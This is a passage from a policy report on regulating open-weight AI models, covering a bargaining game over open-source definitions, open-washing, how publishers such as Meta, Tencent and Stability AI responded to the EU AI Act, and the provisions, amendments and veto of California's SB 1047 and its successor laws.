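| None | None | Near 0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | Near 0 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | Near 0 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
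| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

If the definition of open source tightens from 0.6 to 0.8 and the penalty stays the same, the developer closes the model, which cuts both firms' payoffs by more than half. If the penalty also rises to 0.07, the developer opens the model further but is worse off than with no rule.

The developer gains from the middle rule only because its revenue share rises from 0.53 to 0.97. The specialist accepts that split because the penalty makes the developer's promise to open the model credible. Without the rule, the specialist would refuse, since at that split the developer would keep the model closed and leave the specialist almost nothing.

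This result does not apply well to the EU exemption. At an openness of 0.6, the developer still takes 39 per cent of revenue, but the publisher of an exempt model may not charge for it and can earn money only from optional extras. If the developer received no share of revenue, its payoff at 0.6 would be about −0.04, and it would do better to stay closed and pay the penalty.

### Open-washing

In the game, a single number determines both whether a model is legally open and how easily others can build on it. In practice, a developer can publish the components it loses least by sharing and withhold the ones other people need, which is known as open-washing. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) instead treat openness component by component and discuss data, source code, weights and system prompts, among other components, separately.

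*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) includes open-washing in a taxonomy of "avoision", its term for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Firms can try to stay outside the AI Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or be placed in a category with lighter duties. Open-washing is a way to use the exemption for open-source models.

The Act exempts open-source AI because legislators expect it to benefit research and the economy. Yew and colleagues argue that a firm could take the exemption and give little in return, for example by withholding documentation or limiting access through sign-up forms and restrictive licences. It could also publish a model few others can afford to run, or leave out the safety tools a business would need to use it in the EU. Even a generous release can weaken competition if a large company gives away what smaller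 rivals have to sell.

Yew and colleagues blame the Act's failure to define a free and open-source licence. In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) similarly criticises the exemption for AI systems, which she expects to encourage "openish" products. For models, the European Commission's guidelines on licences have since supplied part of the missing definition, but a publisher can still qualify for exemption while keeping its training code and data secret, or with a model too large for most firms to run.

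There was little direct evidence of such behaviour when Yew and colleagues wrote, because the Act was new. They relied partly on precedents from other fields, such as Japan's use of a research exemption to continue whaling. The incentive may also be modest. They cite estimates that complying with the Act costs up to 400,000 euros for some AI systems and models, but the open-source exemption for models removes only some of the duties.

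Requiring training code and data would make open-washing harder, but RedMonk's survey suggests it would also exclude the models people most want to use. Older data in the appendix to Qiu and colleagues' paper also suggest this. Pythia, T5 and Stable LM, the three models with no fully closed components, scored between 840 and 893 in a public ranking of chatbots. Llama 3, with 80 per cent of its components closed, scored 1,269. If developers of strong models responded as the game predicts, a strict definition would produce few additional open releases unless the duties on non-exempt models became much heavier.

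### What the game leaves out

The game does not include liability. If courts could hold a developer liable for what others do with its weights, more openness would probably raise the developer's expected costs, and it would take a larger penalty to make the developer comply.

The model accounts for misuse only indirectly, by including the developer's own safety work in the cost of release. It leaves out harm to other people, so a rule that benefits both firms could still be bad for the public. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat openness as generally beneficial and that a regulator would also have to consider safety risks.

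In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models misuse and foreign releases directly. He asks how soon different groups would obtain a similar capability through theft, distillation or a competing release if a developer withheld its model. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, publishing the model increases the capability the group can expect to have after t years by a fraction e^(−λt) of the full capability. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, publication adds 39 per cent of the full capability for the attackers and 50 per cent for the defenders after one year.

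Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full capability from publication because they have few other sources for it. Their misuse and the impossibility of recalling weights can outweigh the benefit to defenders, so Commey does not conclude that publication is better. Whether a legal definition should encourage release depends on these harms and benefits as well as on the two firms' profits.

The game also has only one developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a rival that enters in a second period. A customer that uses the first developer's model learns how to adapt it, which makes staying cheaper than switching. When this learning is strong, the first developer charges a low fee at the start to keep the customer later. A law that requires full openness makes the rival's model easier to adopt, so the first developer gives up on keeping the customer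 and charges a high fee before the rival enters.

In one of Xu and colleagues' numerical examples, with learning near the top of the range they allow (0.26), the law raises the first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer puts about 42 per cent less effort into adaptation in that period, and total welfare falls slightly. When learning is weaker, the law leaves welfare unchanged or raises it. The harm can also disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model. However, the law they analyse is a mandate, whereas a developer can decline an exemption.

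The game also leaves out publishers outside the regulator's reach. If the developer in the game closes its model, the specialist has no other model to build on. A real firm could often build on another company's open-weight model, possibly one from abroad, which would make closure less harmful and weaken the developer's bargaining position.

Each player in the game also moves only once, so a developer cannot accept a loss now in the hope of attracting more users later. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* says that little empirical research has examined this trade-off between short-run costs and long-run payoffs.

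The game does not apply to models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, which cannot use the exemption. Their developers bear the cost p however open their models are, so the definition of open source does not affect their decision to publish.

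## What model publishers have done under the EU rules

There is still little evidence of how publishers have responded to the AI Act. It consists mainly of what they write on Hugging Face about the Act and a few decisions to withdraw a model, withhold it from Europeans, or document it with the Act in mind.

### What publishers write on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face for explicit references to the Act. The search covered all public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that run on the platform) created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. They collected about 4.2 million cards (the pages that describe each model, dataset or Space), more than a million user discussions, and the messages attached to more than 70 million commits (saved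 changes to files).

A text search for the Act's name, the abbreviation "AIA" and the regulation's number returned 2,000 cards, 73 discussions and 1,259 commits. Two researchers independently sorted every result into categories, agreed on 96 per cent and settled the rest together. More than half of the results had nothing to do with the Act or were not in English. Many came from repositories for the Arosi language, whose international code is "aia".

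That left 41 discussions, 132 commits and 1,394 cards (0.033 per cent of all cards). Among models alone, about one card in 2,000 mentions the Act.

| What the card contains | Models | Datasets | Spaces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about compliance or responsibility | 955 | 116 | 57 | 1,128 |
| Material that explains the Act or builds on its text | 21 | 77 | 39 | 137 |
| Compliance tool, claim that the Act does not apply, or alleged violation | 36 | 18 | 75 | 129 |
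| Total | 1,012 | 211 | 171 | 1,394 |

Most compliance statements are a sentence or a short paragraph long. One publisher wrote that its licence supports responsible use and ensures compliance with copyright law, data protection law and the AI Act. Other publishers put the responsibility on users. According to one model card, EU law, including the AI Act, applies to what Europeans do with the model.

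A sentence like this in a model card cannot transfer the publisher's own duties. The provider of a general-purpose model must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

In nine model cards, publishers claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. One publisher reasoned that its model is not a general-purpose AI model because the Act sets a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. That threshold appears in the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not in the Act. The publisher may still be right about its model, but a product built on the model can be subject to separate duties.

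Users occasionally accuse publishers of breaking the Act. Fifteen of the 41 discussions contain such an accusation, but one user started ten of them, and other people reported that user for spam in three cases. Four of the remaining five concern licences or copyright.

### Why the count does not measure compliance

A publisher can comply without mentioning the Act on Hugging Face, for example by posting a copyright policy and a training-data summary on its own website. A publisher can also claim compliance in a card without having complied. The search missed private repositories, repositories that require users to accept terms before access, and anything in French or German. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore describe their results as a record of how people refer to the Act, and draw no conclusion about who obeys it.

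The figure of 0.033 per cent is also hard to interpret because most of the 4.2 million cards probably belong to repositories with no duties under the model rules. More than half describe datasets or Spaces. Many of the models are small or specialised, and an ordinary fine-tuned version stays far below the one-third limit at which its maker becomes a provider. AIAL's count of training-data summaries is a better guide because it covers models that need them. About a third of those summaries were missing.

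Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers say nothing because they rely on the exemption for open-source models, but doubt that all of these publishers qualify. The exemption requires an open licence, and an earlier study they cite found that only 37.8 per cent of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. Missing licences are mostly a problem among little-used models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 and found that 85 per cent stated a licence and 61 per cent had a permissive one such as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

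The Hugging Face study collected data only once, so it cannot show whether publishers changed their behaviour when enforcement began. It also cannot cover models that developers decided not to publish.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI withdrew its image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. In a notice that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote, the company said it did this to consolidate its range of models and "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026".

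The quoted words do not name a requirement, but the Act's transparency rules fit the date better than its duties for model providers. From August 2026, the transparency rules require image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The duties for model providers are unlikely to be what was meant, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

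Stability AI might have withdrawn the models for commercial reasons alone. Version 2.1 dates from December 2022, and a student guide from VIPS, an engineering school, advises new projects to use the company's later models, which produce much better images. Even a small compliance task may not be worth the effort for a product the company has already replaced. The Act may have affected the timing of the withdrawal more than the decision itself.

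People could still get the models afterwards. In a Hugging Face forum thread called *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a user who missed the look of the model's pictures asked for someone to bring it back. The official address for version 2 led to an error page, so others pointed to copies, and a volunteer built an online demo. A third party hosts a copy of Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, whose example code still points to the company's address. Users with suitable hardware lost little, but those who wanted a ready-made online service had to depend on volunteers or pay for hosting.

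### Meta's exclusion of European developers

Meta has used its licences to keep its open-weight multimodal Llama models, which accept images as well as text, from Europeans. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no licence for these models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The Llama 3.2 policy has the same clause, and Durner found in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that the models' pages on Hugging Face also blocked downloads from the EU.

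Text-only models are not affected. When a Hugging Face user asked about Llama 3.3 70B in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta replied that the model handles only text.

The exclusion still stood in August 2026. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists a model launched that month and still explains how the restriction works:

- A company based outside the EU may build a product on the models and sell it to customers in the EU.
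- That company may also have developers in its EU offices work on the product.
- A subsidiary outside the EU may use the models even if its parent is European, but affiliates in the EU may not take part in development or distribution.
- People in the EU may use the finished product.

The clause therefore puts European developers at a disadvantage without keeping the technology out of Europe. A start-up in Paris cannot build a document reader on Llama 4, but an American competitor can employ engineers in Paris to build one and sell it to French customers.

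Meta has given two different reasons for withholding models from Europe. In 2024, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, the company wanted to avoid penalties under European privacy law, after regulators said that training on Facebook and Instagram data might be illegal. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reports that for Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta cited "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act.

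Privacy law explains the exclusion better than the AI Act does. Llama 4's training data includes public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's interactions with Meta AI, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 model card*. The AI Act's duties for model providers also apply to text models, which Meta continued to license in Europe. Privacy law is only a partial explanation, because it also protects personal data in text.

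The clause also does not clearly free Meta from the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer avoids becoming a provider only by clearly ruling out any distribution or use of the model in the EU, and Meta expressly allows products that contain these models to be sold there. The clause disqualifies Llama 4 from the exemption for open-source models, although the licence's restriction on companies with very large numbers of users would do so anyway. In a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one participant cited the exclusion of Europeans as a reason to stop calling Llama 4 open source.

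The exclusion may have been partly a bargaining position. The Decoder describes it as part of a continuing dispute in which Meta wanted clearer guidance or looser rules.

Meta has since released a multimodal model without the exclusion. Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a laptop, came out on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no regional limits. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) links the release to Mark Zuckerberg's campaign for American open models that can compete with those of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

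If the AI Act had been the main obstacle, Meta would have had more reason to exclude Europeans once fines became possible. Competition seems to have mattered more by then. Other explanations are possible, such as different training data or the guidance the Commission had published since Llama 4.

### Tencent's regional licences

Tencent's exclusion was broader than Meta's. The licence for its video generator HunyuanVideo, released in December 2024, does not apply at all in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent (2025) used the same wording in September 2025 for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator.

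The notice at the top of the licence gives no reason. The AI Act cannot explain the whole list, because the United Kingdom is outside the EU and had no comparable law. The UK's data protection law closely resembles the EU's, and South Korea's is also strict, so privacy is a plausible common factor. Copyright is another possible concern for a company that trains image and video generators. Both explanations are guesses based on the choice of countries.

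Tencent removed similar limits from its language model Hy3. A preview in April 2026 had geographical restrictions, which hindered its adoption, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. The full version has an Apache 2.0 licence without these restrictions. Tencent presents the licence as a sign of its commitment to openness, but the company also gains customers from it. Tencent names the South Korean e-commerce company Cafe24 as one of the partners that will offer Hy3. The new licence does not change the terms of Tencent's older image and video models.

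### What an excluded European can do

A European who wants to use a multimodal Llama model lawfully can buy a product that a company outside the EU has built on it, work with the model as an employee of such a company (though not on private projects), or ask Meta for permission. Meta invites applications from researchers, public bodies and others whose use its terms prohibit, and decides case by case. For many purposes, choosing another model is simplest. Meta now offers a multimodal alternative, Muse Glimmer, though it is much smaller than the Llama 4 models.

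In practice, little prevents a European from running an excluded model. A block on Hugging Face does not affect copies elsewhere, and Meta confirms that it cannot see what people put into a downloaded model or get out of it. A hobbyist is unlikely to be noticed, but a company takes a greater risk because its customers or investors may ask which models it uses and on what terms.

The legal risk is hard to judge because no court has settled whether copyright protects model weights. Chae and colleagues think this unlikely, since copyright requires a human author. If they are right, users may not need a copyright licence, and the exclusion would bind only people who had agreed to it as a contract. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, but Tencent asks users to click to agree to its licence, which makes it easier to enforce against those who do. Someone who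 gets the files from a third party without agreeing to any terms may be in a stronger position, though European courts could decide differently.

This uncertainty can discourage people from using a model even when nobody enforces the terms. In the forum thread *Hunyuan License?*, a user in the EU, Arunderan, asked whether they could use HunyuanVideo to make videos for YouTube or commercial use, or should avoid the model. They had heard a rumour that a well-known video maker had taken down a clip because of the licence.

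### Publishers that set out to comply

Other publishers kept their models available in Europe and tried to meet the rules. The developers of Apertus, an open model from Swiss public research institutions, say they took account of Swiss data protection law and the AI Act's transparency duties. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a Hugging Face user thanking the developers for that statement. The law was probably only part of the motive, because a public research project has less to lose than a company from disclosing how it trained a model, and often aims to be open.

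Mistral signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Signatories promise to follow the Code, but signing does not prove that a particular model complies. Mistral has commercial reasons to cooperate. As a French company, it can hardly avoid the EU market, and a reputation for compliance may help it sell to European businesses and governments.

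Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in November 2026, three months after fines became possible. The Act did not stop the company from publishing a large model, though it may have affected the timing or preparation in ways outsiders cannot see.

### Compliance costs for small publishers

In their Hugging Face study, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted statements and did not ask publishers how much time or money they had spent on compliance. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of compliance costs, but these are not measurements of what small publishers have paid. Blankvoort and colleagues found adequate training-data summaries from small open-source teams, so the task is feasible, but how many hours it took is unknown.

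A small publisher can also do nothing, and for now the risk of a penalty appears low. According to Soares, the AI Office had 34 people in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team in July 2026, and the Commission had proposed adding 38 staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that called for active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. If it does, it will not contact most small publishers.

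## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over open models

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it had no exemption for open models, and much of the dispute was about whether a developer that published its model's weights could meet the bill's requirements.

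The bill changed several times, and many well-known criticisms concern wording that is not in the final version. This section first describes the provisions of the enrolled text, the version that both houses passed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

### Which models and developers the bill covered

The bill applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The compute threshold was ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

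Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. California's Government Operations Agency could change the compute thresholds starting in 2027, but the dollar amounts could change only through inflation adjustments or a new law.

Most duties fell on the developer, meaning whoever trained a covered model from scratch or created one by fine-tuning above both thresholds. A firm that downloaded a model and adapted it cheaply did not count as a developer. Operators of large computing clusters also had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

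SB 1047 did not cover Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open-weight model of the time. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out in July 2024 that the model's training compute was well under half the bill's threshold. The dispute was about future models.

### What a developer had to do

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model commits with little human oversight, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

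Before training a covered model, the developer had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification;
- be able to shut it down promptly;
- write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions where necessary, that explained how it would test the model and versions derived from it.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make any harm traceable to the model. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

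Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a sensible person would take in the same situation. To judge whether a developer had met this standard, a court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks.

The bill would also have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the state's Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

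The Attorney General could sue developers that broke these rules. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 per cent for later violations. A court could impose it only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages, or a court order to stop a violation before it did harm.

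### Copies and derivative models

The shutdown duty covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies of a covered model counted as derivatives, so a developer had to be able to shut down the model on its own servers but not the copies other people had downloaded. The developer also had to report incidents involving a derivative only if it controlled that derivative.

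SB 1047 would have required a developer to evaluate whether derivatives of its model posed an unreasonable risk, explain how its tests allowed for later modifications, and take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, and some fine-tuned copies. A publisher would therefore have had to consider before release what strangers might do with the weights, although it would not have had to control what they did afterwards.

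The bill voided any contract term that shifted this liability to people in exchange for access to the developer's product, so the publisher could not use a licence to pass it on.

### Who would have been responsible for a fine-tuned model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million and publishes the weights. A startup fine-tunes it for $2 million. A third party uses the startup's version to plan a cyberattack on a power grid, and the attack causes $600 million in damage.

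According to Understanding AI, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024. At that price, the startup's $2 million buys about 2 × 10^24 operations. This is far below both fine-tuning thresholds, so the startup has no duties under the bill. The attacker has none either, but other laws still apply to both. The attacker has committed a crime, and victims could sue the startup if it was negligent.

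The original developer has all the duties described above, but the attack alone does not make it liable. If it tested fine-tuned versions for this kind of misuse, found no serious added danger and followed a sound protocol, it has probably taken reasonable care. If the developer skipped the tests and the attacker could not have succeeded without its model, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation, and the damages could be far higher.

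A flaw in the bill's wording makes this result less certain. The bill counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treats a copy fine-tuned for $2 million as neither a covered model nor a derivative. The legal blog Inside Global Tech also read the definition of a derivative as including the $10 million minimum. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, interpreted it in *Guide to SB 1047* as making the original developer responsible for all fine-tuning below the thresholds.

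The courts would probably have agreed with Mowshowitz. The bill required them to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, and it would make little sense to hold a developer responsible for expensive modifications but not cheap ones. The gap might not have helped the developer much anyway, because the developer had to account for fine-tuning in its tests and could not release the original model if that model posed an unreasonable risk of materially enabling critical harm.

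If the startup spends 15 million dollars instead, it passes the cost threshold but buys only 1.5 × 10^25 operations, half the compute threshold. It still has no duties, and its model is clearly a derivative for which the original developer is responsible. At 2024 prices, the startup would have to spend about 30 million dollars to count as a developer itself.

At 40 million dollars, the startup passes both thresholds. It must write its own protocol before fine-tuning, test the resulting model and hire an auditor. The Attorney General can sue it if its carelessness materially enabled the attack. Mowshowitz concluded that the startup, rather than the original developer, would then be responsible for the model. But the original developer would still have some responsibility under the bill, because its protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous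 covered model.

| Spending on fine-tuning | Operations | Does the startup have a developer's duties? | Who is mainly responsible for the new version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million dollars at 2024 prices | 2 × 10^24 | No | Original developer, though the wording is flawed |
| 15 million dollars at 2024 prices | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Original developer |
| 40 million dollars at 2024 prices | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | Startup |
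| 15 million dollars at a quarter of 2024 prices | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | Startup |

As the last row shows, the cost threshold would eventually have determined which models the bill covered, because computing power was getting cheaper. A startup would have had to count only its own fine-tuning toward the threshold.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that this protected people who build on open models that others have already fine-tuned by an unknown amount.

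### The objections and the August amendments

Wiener amended the bill substantially on 15 August 2024, after months of criticism from technology companies, investors, researchers and open-source groups. Mowshowitz credits the AI company Anthropic with prompting many of the changes.

| Objection | Text before the August amendments | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The standard of safety is vague | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
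| Small fine-tuners could become developers | Compute threshold only, adjustable from 2027 | Fine-tuning must also cost more than 10 million dollars |
| Executives could face prosecution | Annual certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal penalty |
| A new regulator would have too much power | Frontier Model Division | No division; an existing agency and a nine-member board share its main tasks |
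| Nobody can shut down downloaded copies | Shutdown of "a covered model", with no mention of control | Shutdown only of models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Developers cannot choose tests before a model exists | Specific tests identified before training | Testing procedure set before training, specific tests recorded before release |
| The definition of open source is too narrow | Model must be free to obtain, modify and redistribute | No definition |
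| Publishers are liable for what others do | Harm "enabled" by a model or derivative | Harm "materially enabled", but duties for derivatives remain |

The open-source groups Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) complained a week before the amendments that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only as something short of certainty. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Reasonable care is a more familiar standard and does not require a guarantee.

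However, the new standard did not provide the safety tests. Meta had objected in June that no benchmarks existed for the testing the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. House Science Committee Democrats likewise wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that the available standards and evaluations were significantly underdeveloped. A developer would still have had to choose its own tests and perhaps defend them in court. Mowshowitz considered this flexibility better for developers than a government checklist.

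The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the thresholds would not protect startups, because several had raised more than 100 million dollars to train models. But the bill counted only the computing cost of training a single model, so raising that much money did not make a startup subject to it. The firm also claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model. This was wrong even before the August amendments, since the bill already defined developers by how much training they did. The earlier version would, however, have let the Frontier Model Division lower the fine-tuning threshold from 2027, a risk that the 10-million-dollar minimum added in August removed.

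The shutdown rule was open-source developers' most visible concern. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* criticised the rule as it appeared in an earlier version of the bill. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) said that the duty applied only to models developers control, and that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text included this limit only for derivatives. The firm had a point about the wording, and the final text settled the matter by adding "controlled by a developer" to covered models too.

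Academics had little reason to worry about the bill's duties, because a university was very unlikely to spend $10 million on fine-tuning, let alone $100 million on training. Their stronger objection was that the bill could hurt them indirectly, since many researchers depend on models that large companies might stop publishing.

### Liability for what others do with published weights

The August amendments narrowed but did not remove a publisher's liability for other people's use of its weights. Meta had argued in June that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers liable for situations they could not prevent, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* includes an objection by Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation to indefinite liability for hostile retraining.

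Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals. Under the bill's fine-tuning threshold, the original developer remained responsible even for modifications that used nearly a third as much compute as the original training. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every version below that threshold. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, begins to change a model's behaviour.

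In July, when the bill still required reasonable assurance, Understanding AI concluded that the only way for Meta to comply might be to withhold the weights of its largest models. The final text required developers to consider how easily their models could be modified, but not to make harmful modification impossible.

Supporters replied that a developer would be liable only if its own conduct made a difference to whether the harm occurred. Calvin said that a developer would not be responsible if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions. Mowshowitz added that the developer must have failed to take reasonable care, so a harmful fine-tuned version would not be enough by itself to make the developer liable.

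The final text supports these replies, and it may have protected publishers further by making an exception for information accessible from any source other than a covered model or its derivatives. If a cheaper model below the thresholds gave ordinary people the same dangerous instructions, a publisher could have argued that the exception covered its own model's answers.

Supporters also said that negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would still add to existing law, because contracts between software developers and users often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. Either way, the bill would have increased the pressure on developers, because it gave the Attorney General power to sue and because the published protocol and audit reports would have been readily available evidence of what a developer knew.

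It is less clear how a court would have weighed a model's benefits. Understanding AI compared open models to trucks, which are useful even though a few people turn them into bombs, and noted that a model able to help attackers may help defenders more. Mowshowitz was confident that the reasonable care standard takes costs and benefits into account. The bill's list of factors omitted benefits but was not exhaustive, so a developer could have raised them.

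The remaining disagreement was about whether some models should be published at all. Mowshowitz accepted that the bill could stop a release if publishing the weights would seriously increase the risk of catastrophe and no reasonable precaution could reduce that risk. He thought such a model should not be released. Opponents doubted that large models were that dangerous, and feared that cautious company lawyers would also block harmless releases.

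### Which predicted effects followed from the text

The bill would not have banned open-weight models. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, which opposed an earlier version, conceded that it would not ban any existing open-source model but predicted that liability would gradually phase out open source. The final text does not support so broad a prediction, because publishers below the thresholds would have had no duties and those above them could have released a model after taking reasonable care.

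The prediction that some large developers would withhold weights has a stronger basis. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a model that poses a reasonable risk when run on a company's servers could pose an unreasonable one when anyone can download it. The bill applied the same test to open and closed developers, but the test was harder to meet when openly releasing a dangerous model.

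The number of models SB 1047 would have affected depended on the price of computing power. Understanding AI described a possible market in which closed models cost more than $100 million to train and developers kept open models weaker to avoid the bill. It also suggested that cheaper computing and more efficient training might let developers build leading models for less than $100 million, leaving the bill with little effect.

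A developer could publish a very capable open-weight model without coming near the bill's original compute threshold. Kimi K2.5, a later open-weight model, would have needed about 520 trillion training tokens to reach it. Starting in 2027, however, the state agency could have lowered the threshold for models that cost more than 100 million dollars.

SB 1047 would have hurt startups and other customers mainly if large developers had withheld models those customers wanted. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) expressed concern that the bill would further concentrate the industry in a few large companies. This could have happened if the best open-weight models had disappeared, but the direct costs of compliance would have fallen on companies able to spend 100 million dollars on a single training run.

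The concern that developers would leave California had less basis. House Science Committee Democrats warned in a letter to Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from the state, as Meta had withheld multimodal models from Europe. But the bill's duties were not limited to companies based in California, so moving would not clearly have helped. Withholding weights only from California would also have been impractical, because anyone could copy them from another state.

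### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved that version by 30 to 9 the next day.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill judged models by cost and computing power instead of actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, whether or not people used it in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

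Newsom's veto message did not mention open-source or open-weight models. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe and that the state had a role, but he wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems can do. His first objection, that the bill left out smaller models that could be dangerous, conflicted with what open-source groups wanted. A law that also covered those models could have applied to universities, startups and other publishers that fell outside SB 1047's thresholds.

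Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of powerful corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The legislature did not override the veto, and California later passed a different law on frontier AI.

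## The frontier AI laws California and New York passed instead

On 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed another AI safety bill by Scott Wiener, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

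SB 53 and RAISE do not exempt open-weight models, but they do not forbid publishing them. They require developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The open-weight models for which training compute estimates exist seem to fall below the laws' compute threshold.

### Who counts as a developer

The two laws use the same definitions, which the California Department of Technology quotes on its page about SB 53. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that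 it controls or that share its owner.

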